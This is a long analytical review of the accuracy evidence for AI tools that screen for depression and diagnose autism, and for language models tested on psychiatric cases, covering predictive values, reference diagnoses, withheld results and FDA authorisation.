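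This argument resembles the earlier one for the 76% ceiling, but the kappa of 0.28 comes from ordinary clinical interviews, not the SCID, so a perfect model should score higher. If a model scores 75%, a regulator still has to find out whether the errors are in the labels or in the model's predictions, because only the model's errors will result in healthy people being sent for assessment.

Chang also argues that fewer than 4% of US primary-care visits include mental health screening, so a tool that gives a usable answer for 65% of patients would be a fifteenfold improvement. That figure includes wrong answers. If the tool gave answers for 650 of 1,000 patients, with 75% sensitivity and specificity and 10% prevalence among those 650, it would produce about 49 true positives and 146 false positives.

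The matter was still unsettled when Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company was closing and releasing its models to the public. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, by Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, describes a successor trained on speech from about 35,000 people, again with questionnaire scores as labels. The accompanying software lets a user choose what share of people get no result and excludes them from both sensitivity and specificity. This makes it easy to improve the published figures by withholding results for difficult patients, so anyone comparing two such tools should do so at the same rate of inconclusive results.

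### Calls to a health insurer

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used recordings of calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. The model came from another company, Ellipsis Health, and analysed the words and the sound of the member's voice. The case manager read out the PHQ-9 during each call, and staff removed that part before the model processed the recording. On 671 calls that the developers had not seen, sensitivity and specificity were both 72% for detecting a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts.

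About 56% of those members scored 10 or more, which gives a PPV of about 77%. At 10% prevalence, the PPV would be 22%. Most of the calls (84%) were with mental health case managers, so most of these people had difficulties that someone already knew about.

Even the 72% calls for caution. It comes from the threshold at which sensitivity equals specificity on the test calls, but a clinic would have to set its threshold in advance. The researchers, who worked for the insurer and the developer, also acknowledge that mistakes in separating the two speakers affected the removal of the questionnaire, so the model may have received some of the answers it was supposed to predict. The paper also gives the same AUC (0.81) and the same sensitivity and specificity (72%) for every subgroup of the test calls by age, sex, type of call and social disadvantage, including one with only 51 people. Real subgroups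 almost never match that exactly. The overall figures may have been copied into those tables, and I would want to see the original subgroup figures before believing that the model works equally well for everyone.

### The wider evidence on voice, phones, records and posts

In *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) pooled 105 studies. Many had tested several models, so the reviewers took the best and worst results from each study. The best results averaged 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and the worst averaged 63% and 60%. Nearly half of the studies used a PHQ questionnaire as the reference, and on average 45.9% of participants were depressed.

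Studies with clinicians' diagnoses are fewer and smaller. In *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) excluded studies that relied only on self-completed questionnaires and found 34 studies, with 37 evaluations and a median of 118 participants. Researchers had tested the model on a separately collected dataset in 32% of the evaluations and in a real clinical or community setting in 8%. Only one evaluation was for anxiety, too few to support any claim about screening for it by voice.

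Models that use phone data, such as movement, sleep and screen time, have even less evidence behind them. Morgado reports accuracies above 90% for anxiety in some studies, but the median sample is about 60 people and only 2% of studies tested a model on outside data. If half of those 60 people are ill, specificity is measured on only the other 30, so a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the PPV at 10% prevalence could then be anywhere from 21% to 60%. The same behaviour can also have different causes, since someone who rarely leaves home may be depressed, unemployed or working remotely.

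For health records, the decision trees of Tonge and Adams had low sensitivity, and their PPV can't be calculated without the matching specificity. The problem is worse for social media, where studies often have no diagnosis to compare with. The people who checked the Bluesky labels, for example, judged posts and did not examine patients.

The table puts the usable figures together. Its last row is for the PHQ-9 itself, scored against interviews by Negeri and colleagues.

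| Test | Scored against | Sensitivity, specificity | PPV in the study | PPV at 10% | PPV at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kintsugi voice tool (Mazur and colleagues) | PHQ-9 | 71%, 74% | 69% | 23% | 40% |
| Insurer calls (Karlin and colleagues) | PHQ-8 | 72%, 72% | 77% | 22% | 39% |
| Speech studies, best results (Maran and colleagues) | Mixed, often PHQ | 84%, 83% | 81% | 35% | 55% |
| Speech studies, worst results (Maran and colleagues) | Mixed, often PHQ | 63%, 60% | 64% | 15% | 28% |
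| PHQ-9 questionnaire (Negeri and colleagues) | Clinical interview | 85%, 85% | 47% | 39% | 59% |

### How a nine-question form compares

The PHQ-9 is free and takes a few minutes. Among 1,000 people at 10% prevalence, it finds 85 of the 100 with depression and wrongly flags 135 others, compared with 71 and 239 for the voice tool. Because it does better on both counts, choosing between them doesn't require weighing missed cases against false positives. The PHQ-9's advantage may be a little larger than this, because when Negeri and colleagues looked only at people who weren't already diagnosed or in treatment, its specificity rose to 89%, which raises the PPV to 46%.

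The PHQ-9's measured sensitivity also depends on which interview it is compared with. It was only 64% against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers read out without using clinical judgement. Those interviews produce more false positive diagnoses of their own, and when the PHQ-9 correctly screens such a person as negative, the result counts as a missed case.

Changing the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. These are the results per 1,000 people at 10% prevalence, using the accuracy figures from clinical interviews:

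| PHQ-9 cut-off | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 423 | 19% |
| 10 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 15 | 52 | 36 | 59% |

A cut-off of 10 maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues point out that this is not a clinical reason to prefer it. A clinic with one overworked psychologist might reasonably choose 15.

Voice tools could reach people who never get a questionnaire. This benefit depends on the clinic having time to assess hundreds of people with positive results, which seems doubtful if it had no time to hand out a questionnaire.

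### Matching a questionnaire is not detecting depression

The first two rows of the table make the models look more accurate than they are, because "depressed" there means a high questionnaire score. On the PHQ-9, people report how often each of the nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks. The score can't rule out bereavement or a thyroid disorder as the explanation, or a past manic episode, as a diagnosis requires.

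*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) compared PHQ-9 scores with SCID interviews in 9,242 people from 44 studies. On the PHQ-9, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while the interviews found major depression in 12.1%. A test with 85% sensitivity and specificity would produce a similar gap, since at that prevalence it would flag about 10% of people correctly and 13% wrongly. Raising the cut-off to 14 brought the average prevalence close to the interview figure, but estimates in individual studies still differed from their interview results by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

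Two methods may find similar numbers of cases but identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compares a stricter way of scoring the questionnaire with an interview in 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire identified 2.7% as currently depressed and the interview 3.9%, but only 1.5% were positive on both, which is just over half of the questionnaire's cases. The kappa for agreement between the two methods was 0.43.

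A model that reproduced PHQ-9 scores perfectly would get 100% in the studies by Mazur and Karlin. Against an interview it would do no better than the PHQ-9, with a PPV of 39% at 10% prevalence. The real voice tool adds its own errors to the questionnaire's. If its answer depends only on whether someone's PHQ-9 score is above the cut-off, its sensitivity for depression as diagnosed by interview is

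0.85 × 0.713 + 0.15 × 0.265 = 65%,

and the share of people without depression whom it flags is

0.15 × 0.713 + 0.85 × 0.265 = 33%.

At 10% prevalence, that means 65 true positives and 299 false positives, a PPV of 18%. This estimate is probably somewhat too low, since people with real depression tend to score well above the cut-off and may also sound more depressed. Only a study with interviews can show by how much.

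A model's score may sometimes be more accurate than the questionnaire. Karlin and colleagues selected 42 calls where the model's score and the PHQ-8 differed by at least two severity categories, and asked therapists to listen without knowing either score. The therapists agreed with the model twice as often as with the PHQ-8. But their ratings, like the model's, were based on the conversation without the questionnaire, so they may have made the same mistakes. Someone can chat cheerfully to an insurer's case manager and still answer honestly, a few minutes later, that she has felt hopeless nearly every day.

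### What a second assessment can do

Screening programmes are supposed to follow a positive result with a proper assessment. In the first example, the model flagged 80 people with depression and 180 without. Suppose a clinician assesses all 260 with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and makes errors independently of the model. That leaves 68 true positives and 18 false ones, so the PPV rises from 31% to 79%. The clinician misses 12 of the people with depression, in addition to the 20 the model missed. If each assessment takes an hour, the clinic spends nearly four hours for every person it correctly identifies.

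An assessment that accurate probably needs a structured interview. If family doctors relied on their unaided judgement instead, with its measured sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 81%, 40 true and 34 false positives would remain, and 60 of the 100 people with depression would go undiagnosed.

This independence is easy to lose, because a clinician who knows that the software has flagged a patient may look harder for symptoms and interpret doubtful ones as depression. If that raised sensitivity to 95% but lowered specificity to 60%, the clinician would confirm 76 true and 72 false positives, and the PPV would be 51%. A clinic can reduce this bias by having the assessor complete the interview before opening the result, but if only patients with positive results are referred, the referral itself reveals the result. Including some patients with negative results would make the referral less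 revealing and show how many cases the model misses.

The PHQ-9 is a quick but poor way to confirm a voice result, because the voice tool was trained on PHQ-9 scores. Under the same assumption as before, 85 people with depression and 135 without would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and the voice tool would flag 71% of each group. The clinic would have 61 true and 96 false positives, a PPV of 39%. Giving everyone the PHQ-9 from the start would produce the same PPV and find 24 more people with depression.

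### After a positive result

There is no good evidence that screening for depression with the PHQ-9 makes people better off. In 2021, Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had used the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 and randomly assigned people to be screened or not. Its participants had had a heart attack or a similar emergency in the past year and weren't already being treated for depression. One group's doctors received the screening results, a second group's doctors received them and could also offer a programme of depression care, and a third group got usual care. The trial found no benefit, but only 7% of participants screened positive, fewer than 40 in each group whose doctors received the results, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

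National bodies interpret the evidence differently. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening, while its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee do not.

The studies of these tools didn't follow anyone long enough to measure the harms of a false positive, but some are easy to predict. The person may worry, spend time and money on appointments, or take an antidepressant with side effects and no prospect of benefit. If a bad fortnight caused the high score, the person's mood will probably improve on its own, and both doctor and patient may credit the drug. The assessment also takes up a professional's time that could have gone to someone with severe depression.

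The result can also reach organisations outside the clinic. In the study of insurance calls, the company holding the recordings was part of the organisation that pays for members' care. Chang describes Kintsugi's software as running in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". Someone flagged that way might never learn of the result and so be unable to dispute it.

Missed cases are a serious argument for screening despite its false positives. Karlin and colleagues cite estimates that about half of people with depression go undetected in high-income countries, and 80% to 90% in poorer ones. They put the average delay between first symptoms and first treatment at 11 years for mental health conditions in general. Mazur and colleagues consider the risk from their voice tool's false negatives minimal, because doctors are meant to use it only as an aid and its share of false negatives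 is similar to that of other screening tools. But an aid can still do harm if doctors rely on its negative results. At 10% prevalence, a negative result from the tool lowers the chance of depression from 10% to about 4%, which is somewhat reassuring but not enough for a doctor to stop asking about depression when a patient seems unwell.

Confirming diagnoses by interview doesn't prevent overdiagnosis in the second sense, where people meet the criteria but gain nothing from the diagnosis. Mazur and colleagues note that many people with a mild episode manage it without therapy or medication. A screening tool would find more of these people than ordinary practice does, because severely ill people are more likely to seek help on their own.

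No trial of an AI tool that screens for depression or anxiety appears to have measured overdiagnosis in either sense. Research on voice tools hasn't reached the stage before such a trial. In the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, no evaluation had applied a finished model to new patients before their diagnoses were known. Chang cites a customer who measured a 19-fold return on investment, but that isn't a health outcome.

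A trial could measure overdiagnosis by randomly assigning patients to screening or usual care, interviewing everyone at the start without telling their doctors the results, and following both groups for at least a year. Comparing new diagnoses with the first interviews would show how many people were diagnosed without meeting the criteria. Comparing the two groups would show the other kind of overdiagnosis, in which a diagnosis doesn't help the patient. If the screened group had 40 more diagnoses and 30 more prescriptions per 1,000 people, but the same symptoms and ability to work a year later, most of the extra diagnoses would not have helped the patients.

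## Reading the evidence for authorised autism diagnosis aids

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised machine-learning software from two companies to help diagnose autism in young children. Cognoa's product, now called Canvas Dx, analyses questionnaires and home videos. EarliPoint, from EarliTec Diagnostics, tracks where a child looks. Unlike the researchers who used the autism face photos, both companies compared their software with specialists' diagnoses of real patients. The FDA publishes summaries of the results, but several of the percentages in them cover only some of the children in the trials.

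### How Canvas Dx reaches a result

Canvas Dx is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent or doctor is worried about their development. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), some of them Cognoa employees, describe the process in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*:

1. A parent answers 18 or 21 questions in a phone app, depending on the child's age.
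2. The parent uploads two short home videos. A trained analyst watches them and answers another 28 or 33 questions about the child's behaviour.
3. A doctor answers 13 or 15 more.
4. The software turns the 64 answers into a single score between 1 and 6.
5. A score above an upper threshold gives a positive result and a score below a lower one gives a negative result. A child whose score falls between them gets no result.

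The software consists of gradient-boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. These are a long series of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Cognoa and the FDA agreed on a minimum PPV of 65% and a minimum negative predictive value (NPV, the share of negative results that are correct) of 85%. Cognoa then chose thresholds that met both minimums on its training data. Moving the thresholds further apart generally makes the remaining results more accurate but leaves more children without a result. The trial had to measure how many children got no result, but the FDA set no limit on that number.

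### Who made the reference diagnoses

The trial enrolled 711 children at 14 American sites, and 425 of them completed both the device's questionnaires and a specialist's assessment. The pandemic prevented about 100 of the missing assessments. One specialist examined each child using the DSM-5 criteria, and a second specialist watched a video of the examination. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided.

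The first two specialists disagreed about 21% of the children. If each diagnosed autism in about 29% of the children, the share in the final diagnoses, their kappa was about 0.49. The DSM-5 field trials found a kappa of 0.69 for autism, even though their clinicians interviewed the children separately, which usually lowers agreement. Agreement may have been lower in Cognoa's trial partly because every child had a suspected delay, so few were easy to rule out.

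In 57% of the cases that a third specialist had to decide, that specialist disagreed with the doctor who had examined the child. The reference diagnosis for about 12% of all the children therefore came from two specialists who had only seen a video.

### Counting the children without a result

The FDA's decision summary, which a consultancy has republished as Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, gives the counts. Megerian and colleagues also separate the children who had another developmental or behavioural condition from those who had none:

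| Device result | Autism | Another condition | Typical development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

Among the children who got a result, 63 of 64 with autism tested positive, a sensitivity of 98%. Of the 71 without autism, 56 tested negative, a specificity of 79%. The positive predictive value was 81% (63 of 78) and the negative predictive value was 98% (56 of 57). All four figures leave out the 290 children (68% of the total) who got no result.

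When children who got no result are included, the device correctly identified 52% of the autistic children (63 of 122) and correctly ruled out autism in 18% of the others (56 of 303). It wrongly flagged 15 children, which is 21% of the non-autistic children who got a result but only 5% of all the non-autistic children. In its 2021 announcement, the FDA reported a specificity of 78.9%, which counts only children who got a result, but described the risk of a false positive as 15 in 303, which counts all the non-autistic children.

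Megerian and colleagues write that without the no-result option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. This is a mistake, because those figures count all 290 missing results as wrong answers, and a device that had to give a yes or no result would get some of them right. Tossing a coin for each one would give an expected sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 57%.

The PPV is easy to miscalculate too. Applying the usual formula to the published sensitivity and specificity and the trial's 29% prevalence gives 65% instead of 81%. The formula assumes that autistic and non-autistic children are equally likely to get a positive or negative result, but 52% of the autistic children got one, compared with 23% of the others. The calculation should use the share of all children in each group who tested positive, including those who got no result in the total. That share was 51.6%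 for children with autism and 5.0% for those without.

At 10% prevalence, these rates would give 52 true positives and 45 false positives per 1,000 children, a PPV of 54%. Another 737 children would get no result. The PPV might be higher in a clinic that sees more children with typical development, since none of the 40 such children in the trial tested positive. With a sample that small, though, the actual false positive rate in this group could be as high as 9%.

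Prevalence also explains why the trial's PPV was 88% for boys but only 60% for girls, even though sensitivity (100% and 92%) and specificity (82% and 75%) were fairly similar. Among the children who got a result, 57% of the boys had autism, compared with 29% of the girls, so a girl's positive result was more likely to be wrong.

### Is it better to give no answer?

Megerian and colleagues argue that the device could settle the clearer cases in primary care and leave specialists more time for the others. According to figures they cite, primary-care doctors make only about 1% of American autism diagnoses, and families may wait up to 18 months for a specialist. The device's mistakes were also fairly mild. All 15 children with false positives had another developmental condition, and in five cases one of the specialists had diagnosed autism.

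The aid gave no result for 58 of the 122 autistic children, after their parents, an analyst and a doctor had all filled in the questionnaires. These children would still have needed further assessment. The FDA counts it as a benefit that a missing result may prompt further testing, but this is a weak argument because a worried doctor could have ordered the tests anyway.

The trial gives little support for the hope that the children without a result were the ones specialists also found hard to diagnose. Specialists were completely certain about 71% of the autistic children who tested positive and 64% of those who got no result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also completely certain about 95% of the 40 children with typical development, yet 26 of the 40 got no result.

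The FDA also expects the device to lead to earlier diagnosis. It compares the average age at diagnosis in the United States, 4.3 years, with 2.8 years in the trial. However, the autistic children in the trial were 3.0 years old on average, and specialists diagnosed them without seeing the device's results. The age at diagnosis was low because Cognoa recruited young children, so it isn't evidence that the software speeds up diagnosis.

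### EarliPoint and uncertain experts

A child being assessed with EarliPoint watches videos of social scenes while a camera and near-infrared light track the eyes 120 times a second. The tracking is accurate to half a degree, or about half a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. Software compares the child's looking pattern with a model of typical looking, then gives a diagnosis and three scores, for social disability, verbal ability and non-verbal ability. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta (2023), the hospital group whose autism centre developed the tool, calls it "biomarker-based" in its launch announcement.

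EarliTec tested the system on 475 children aged 16 to 30 months at six sites. Expert clinicians made the reference diagnoses and rated their own certainty. The 2022 filing, also republished by Innolitics, reports these results:

| Children | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71.0% (157 of 221) | 80.7% (205 of 254) |
| Experts more than 80% certain | 335 | 78.0% (117 of 150) | 85.4% (158 of 185) |
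| Experts 80% certain or less | 140 | 56.3% (40 of 71) | 68.1% (47 of 69) |

The middle row describes the children for whom a clinician least needs help. In the bottom row, 51% of the children had autism according to the experts. A positive result raised the probability of autism to 65% and a negative one lowered it to 40%, so a doctor who was unsure would remain unsure after either result.

The experts' errors could explain much of the drop in balanced accuracy from 82% to 62%. If EarliPoint's true accuracy was the same in both groups, and the experts made no mistakes when they were certain, the formula for random label errors implies that they were wrong about 31% of the children they were uncertain about. That is plausible, because experts who feel 70% certain should be wrong about 30% of the time. But some children may also be harder to classify from where they look. Reassessing the 140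 children a few years later could help separate the two explanations.

Because the FDA had already authorised Cognoa's device, EarliTec only had to show that its own was "substantially equivalent". Its filing argues that EarliPoint's sensitivity and specificity "are higher than the CanvasDx and hence the two devices are substantially equivalent". The comparison uses 51.6% and 18.5% for Canvas Dx, the figures that treat every missing result as an error. It is more informative to ask what each device would do with the same 1,000 children, 287 of them autistic, as in Cognoa's trial:

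| Outcome per 1,000 children | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic, positive result | 148 | 204 |
| Not autistic, positive result | 35 | 138 |
| Autistic, negative result | 2 | 83 |
| Not autistic, negative result | 132 | 575 |
| No result | 682 | 0 |
| PPV | 81% | 60% |

EarliPoint would identify more of the autistic children than Canvas Dx, but it would still miss 83 and would wrongly flag about four times as many children. At 10% prevalence, its PPV would be 29%. The trials differed in setting and in the children's ages, so the table is only a rough guide to which device would do better in a particular clinic.

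The filing also says that EarliPoint's performance differed by sex and by race or ethnicity, "like the CanvasDx device study". Megerian and colleagues reported no such differences in that study, so the filing may be missing the word "no".

### Later versions

A 2023 version of EarliPoint, described by Innolitics, relied on the same 475 children, as did the version that the FDA (2025) cleared in March 2025. The 2025 version is no longer restricted to specialised developmental centres. EarliTec called this change a clarification, but it could lower the PPV a lot, because autism is probably less common among the children whom other clinicians test.

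In March 2026 the FDA extended the age limit to 95 months, according to Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*. A new trial in children aged 31 to 95 months had found a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 78.6%. The new version can also give a "borderline" result.

Innolitics' summary of the file gives 80.2% and 81.3% for the full age range. Both figures are higher than in either trial, which is impossible if they combine all the children. The figures may leave out children with borderline results, or the summary may be wrong.

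Cognoa changed its thresholds in 2023 so that more children would get a result, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*. In April 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that lets the company adjust the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without a new application if it follows agreed procedures. Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* reports that Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that clearance. The 2021 accuracy figures may therefore not apply to the version doctors use today.

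### Canvas Dx in ordinary clinics

*Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of authorised products, reports an analysis of 254 children prescribed Canvas Dx. The device gave a result for 63% of them, with a PPV of 92.4% and an NPV of 97.6%. The PPV was higher than in the trial mostly because more of the children had autism, about 55% compared with 29%. At the trial's prevalence, the PPV would have been 80%, almost the same as the trial's. The specialists who made the reference diagnoses used the device's own questionnaires and videos, so a misleading video could have led both them and the software to the same wrong answer.

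The analysis does provide better evidence for withholding results. The researchers tried moving the thresholds closer together, so that about 81% of children would get a result. Of the 45 extra results, 16 would have been wrong, compared with 10 of the original 160. A doctor could reasonably prefer no result to one that is wrong more than a third of the time.

Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) followed 80 children in primary care for *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, a study sponsored by Cognoa. The device gave 42 of them a result, and all 42 results matched the doctor's diagnosis. However, the doctors saw the result before making the diagnosis, so this agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. Only two of the results were negative. The device therefore ruled out autism in just 2 of the 32 children who did not have it. (The paper's table gives their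 number as 40, but its entries add up to 32.)

Children diagnosed with autism in the study waited an average of 39 days for the diagnosis, compared with typical waits of 180 to 264 days for a first appointment at specialist centres. The doctors had prior training in diagnosing autism, and the study had no comparison group without the device, so much of the shorter wait may come from avoiding the specialist queue. Three of the seven doctors agreed that the device saved them time overall.

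*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports a test of a newer version on 28 children in a specialist clinic in Washington. The tool gave a result for 22 of them, correctly identifying 16 of the 17 with autism and 4 of the 5 without. The 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 38% to 96% because only five of the children with a result did not have autism.

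This version divides children without a result into low, moderate and high bands. In the data used to develop the bands, 5% of children in the low band, 25% in the moderate band and 35% in the high band had autism. The bands give doctors some guidance, though even in the high band most children did not have autism.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA (2022) placed autism diagnosis aids for children in class II, whose devices must meet special conditions. The maker has to test the device against a reference diagnosis and report its sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values. It also has to check the software, show that doctors can use the device correctly, and explain on the label how it chose the thresholds. The label must state that the device cannot make a diagnosis on its own. The FDA tells doctors to also consider the patient's history and other clinical evidence.

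Cognoa's label also warns that results may be unreliable in children with conditions that the trial excluded, including epilepsy, deafness and fragile X syndrome.

None of these conditions requires a company to show that doctors diagnose autism more accurately with the device than without it, or that children benefit. A trial could test both by randomly assigning clinics to use the device or not, and having specialists assess all the children without knowing the device's results.

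The FDA reviews these aids as neurological devices. A count of authorised AI devices by medical field could therefore include none for mental health, even though the DSM includes autism and *Digital Mental Health* lists Canvas Dx as a product for psychiatric diagnosis. The FDA's category for these aids covers only autism in children, and an "equivalent" device must have the same intended use, so a company seeking to sell a test for depression could not rely on either aid as a precedent.

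## Testing language models that give diagnoses

Researchers who test a language model on written descriptions of people need a reference diagnosis for each person. It usually comes from one of three places:

- **A textbook author.** The author picked the facts to fit the diagnosis, so a match shows that the model can read a tidy case as the author intended.
- **A hospital record.** A match shows that the model reaches the same conclusion as the hospital's doctors, who may be wrong.
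- **A structured interview.** The interviewer asked about each symptom in turn. The model often has to work from some other conversation, in which nobody asked.

A score of 75% is therefore a different achievement in each case, and scores from different tests can't be ranked against each other.

### Surplus diagnoses in textbook cases

The American Psychiatric Association publishes a book of teaching cases for the DSM-5-TR. Each case describes a patient in several paragraphs, and the author's diagnoses appear separately. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (2026), Sarma, Hanss and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, gave these cases to three OpenAI models. When the researchers simply asked for diagnoses, the best model, GPT-4o, found 76.7% of the case authors' diagnoses, and 40.4% of the diagnoses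 it gave were correct (its PPV).

A model can give one patient several diagnoses, so PPV here is the share of diagnoses that are correct, not the share of people. GPT-4o's PPV was 40.4%, so it gave about three wrong diagnoses for every two correct ones.

The researchers then tried decision trees from a professional handbook on telling disorders apart, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*. They turned the handbook's branching charts into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. The model answered each question from the case description, and its answers determined the next question and the final diagnosis. The researchers had to reword many questions using a training set of cases, because the models confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic" (describing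 thoughts that feel alien to the person having them).

With the trees, GPT-4o's PPV rose to 65.3% and its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. For every 100 diagnoses the authors intended, that works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 77 | 113 | 23 |
| With decision trees | 71 | 38 | 29 |

The trees removed about 75 wrong diagnoses, but also 6 right ones. That is an acceptable result for most purposes, but not if one of the six was bipolar disorder in someone about to start an antidepressant.

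In the international survey with written cases, doctors chose the reference diagnosis in 66% of assessments. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 77%, because each doctor had to choose one diagnosis, while GPT-4o could list any number.

*Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* shows how much measured accuracy depends on the number of diagnoses allowed. Wang and Jiang gave ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians 35 case questions from American licensing exams and asked each for ten possible diagnoses per case. ChatGPT-4o was more accurate than the clinicians when a correct answer anywhere in the ten counted. When only the first answer counted, its accuracy fell by 69 percentage points, to at most 31%, while the clinicians' fell by 26 points. For a patient with one disorder, a list of ten diagnoses has a positive predictive value (PPV) of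 at most 10%, so top-ten accuracy is a very poor measure of overdiagnosis.

### Checking diagnoses in pairs

*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, tested four models from 2025 on 106 cases from the book. The case authors had given 163 diagnoses in all. Two of the models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer.

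With the basic prompt, o3-pro gave 183 diagnoses, of which 135 matched the authors' and 48 did not. It missed 28 of the authors' diagnoses. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 135/183, or 74%, and its sensitivity was 135/163, or 83%. The paper reports 76% and 82% because it calculates each figure per case and then averages across cases, so every case counts equally. With this averaging, PPV ranged from 53% to 78% across the models and prompts.

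The study also tested a way of removing surplus diagnoses:

1. Take the model's list of diagnoses for a case and pick two of them.
2. In a fresh prompt, ask whether the patient needs both, or whether one of them explains the case better. Adjustment disorder, for instance, may be unnecessary if the patient has major depression.
3. If the model keeps only one, delete the other from the list.
4. Repeat with the remaining pairs until every pair has survived or only one diagnosis is left.

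The published counts show what the check deleted:

| Model | Diagnoses before and after | Right ones deleted | Wrong ones deleted | PPV before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257, 200 | 3 | 54 | 48%, 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 233, 192 | 5 | 36 | 54%, 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213, 188 | 6 | 19 | 60%, 64% |
| o3-pro | 183, 166 | 9 | 8 | 74%, 76% |

The check worked very well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had given the most surplus diagnoses. For o3-pro it deleted more correct diagnoses than wrong ones, although deleting 17 at random would have removed even more correct ones (12 or 13). Sarma concludes that such checks still help when the model already reasons, and the statistical test found no significant difference between the two types of model. But with so few deletions, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and I wouldn't use the check with o3-pro on this evidence.

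The check also can't identify people who are well, because it compares diagnoses in pairs and so can never delete the last one.

Only one of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, and all four models diagnosed something in it. With only one such case, each model's true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The four models' results don't count as four separate trials, because something in the case description may have misled them all. The basic prompt had also told them that the patient had "one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses".

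A model might also do well because it had seen the book during training. To check, Sarma gave each model the opening of each case and asked for the next sentences. None reproduced a single sentence exactly. This makes word-for-word memorising unlikely, though a model could still have learned from other people's discussions of the cases.

### One diagnosis or two

*MentalBench* contains 24,750 invented cases covering 23 disorders. Psychiatrists helped to turn the DSM-5 criteria into a network of rules, a program drew sets of symptoms from it, and language models wrote these up as cases of 150 to 200 words. The model being tested chooses from four diagnoses. There are four types of case:

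| Type of case | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's notes with all the symptoms needed | 94% | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Patient's own account with some symptoms missing | 90% | 91% | 88% | 84% |
| Two diagnoses both plausible | 22% | 15% | 35% | 53% |
| Two at first plausible, but a detail rules one out | 70% | 75% | 60% | 9% |

For the last two types, the prompt asks for one or more answers, and only the exact set counts as correct. A program that always named both plausible disorders would score 100% on the third row and 0% on the fourth, while one that always named a single disorder would score 0% on the third. The table suggests that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lean towards naming one disorder, which counts as underdiagnosis. Gemma, a smaller model that anyone can download, leans towards naming two, which counts as overdiagnosis.

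All the models did much better on the cases in the fourth row when the researchers told them that only one answer was correct, so a lack of information about the criteria doesn't explain these errors. The models could pick the likelier disorder but couldn't determine when to give only one diagnosis. Doctors can't provide that hint in practice, because the number of disorders is part of what they want to find out.

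The researchers deliberately gave the patients in the second row too few symptoms for a diagnosis, for example three symptoms of depression instead of five, to imitate people who mention only their main complaints. The "correct" answer in that example is still major depression, and "no disorder" isn't among the options, so a model that applied the DSM strictly to the symptoms given would have nothing to choose. Scores on this row therefore measure how well a model guesses the disorder from a partial account. Such a guess is useful for deciding what to ask next, but a clinic that treated it as the final answer would be overdiagnosing.

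### Hospital records

Real records are messier than textbook cases. The largest test on real records is *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, published in January 2026. Sun, Yu and colleagues removed the admission diagnosis from the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres, then asked three models for the most likely diagnosis. They compared the models' answers with the discharge diagnosis, which a senior doctor had confirmed.

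GPT-4 did best. It gave exactly the right ICD-10 diagnosis for 71.7% of patients and a closely related one for 16.3%, and it was wrong about the other 12.0%. Exact accuracy varied a good deal:

| Group | Exact match, GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Substance use disorders | 86% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 77% |
| Mood disorders | 75% |
| Anxiety and stress-related disorders | 68% |
| Behavioural disorders starting in childhood, including ADHD | 45% |
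| Patients aged 17 or under | 61% |
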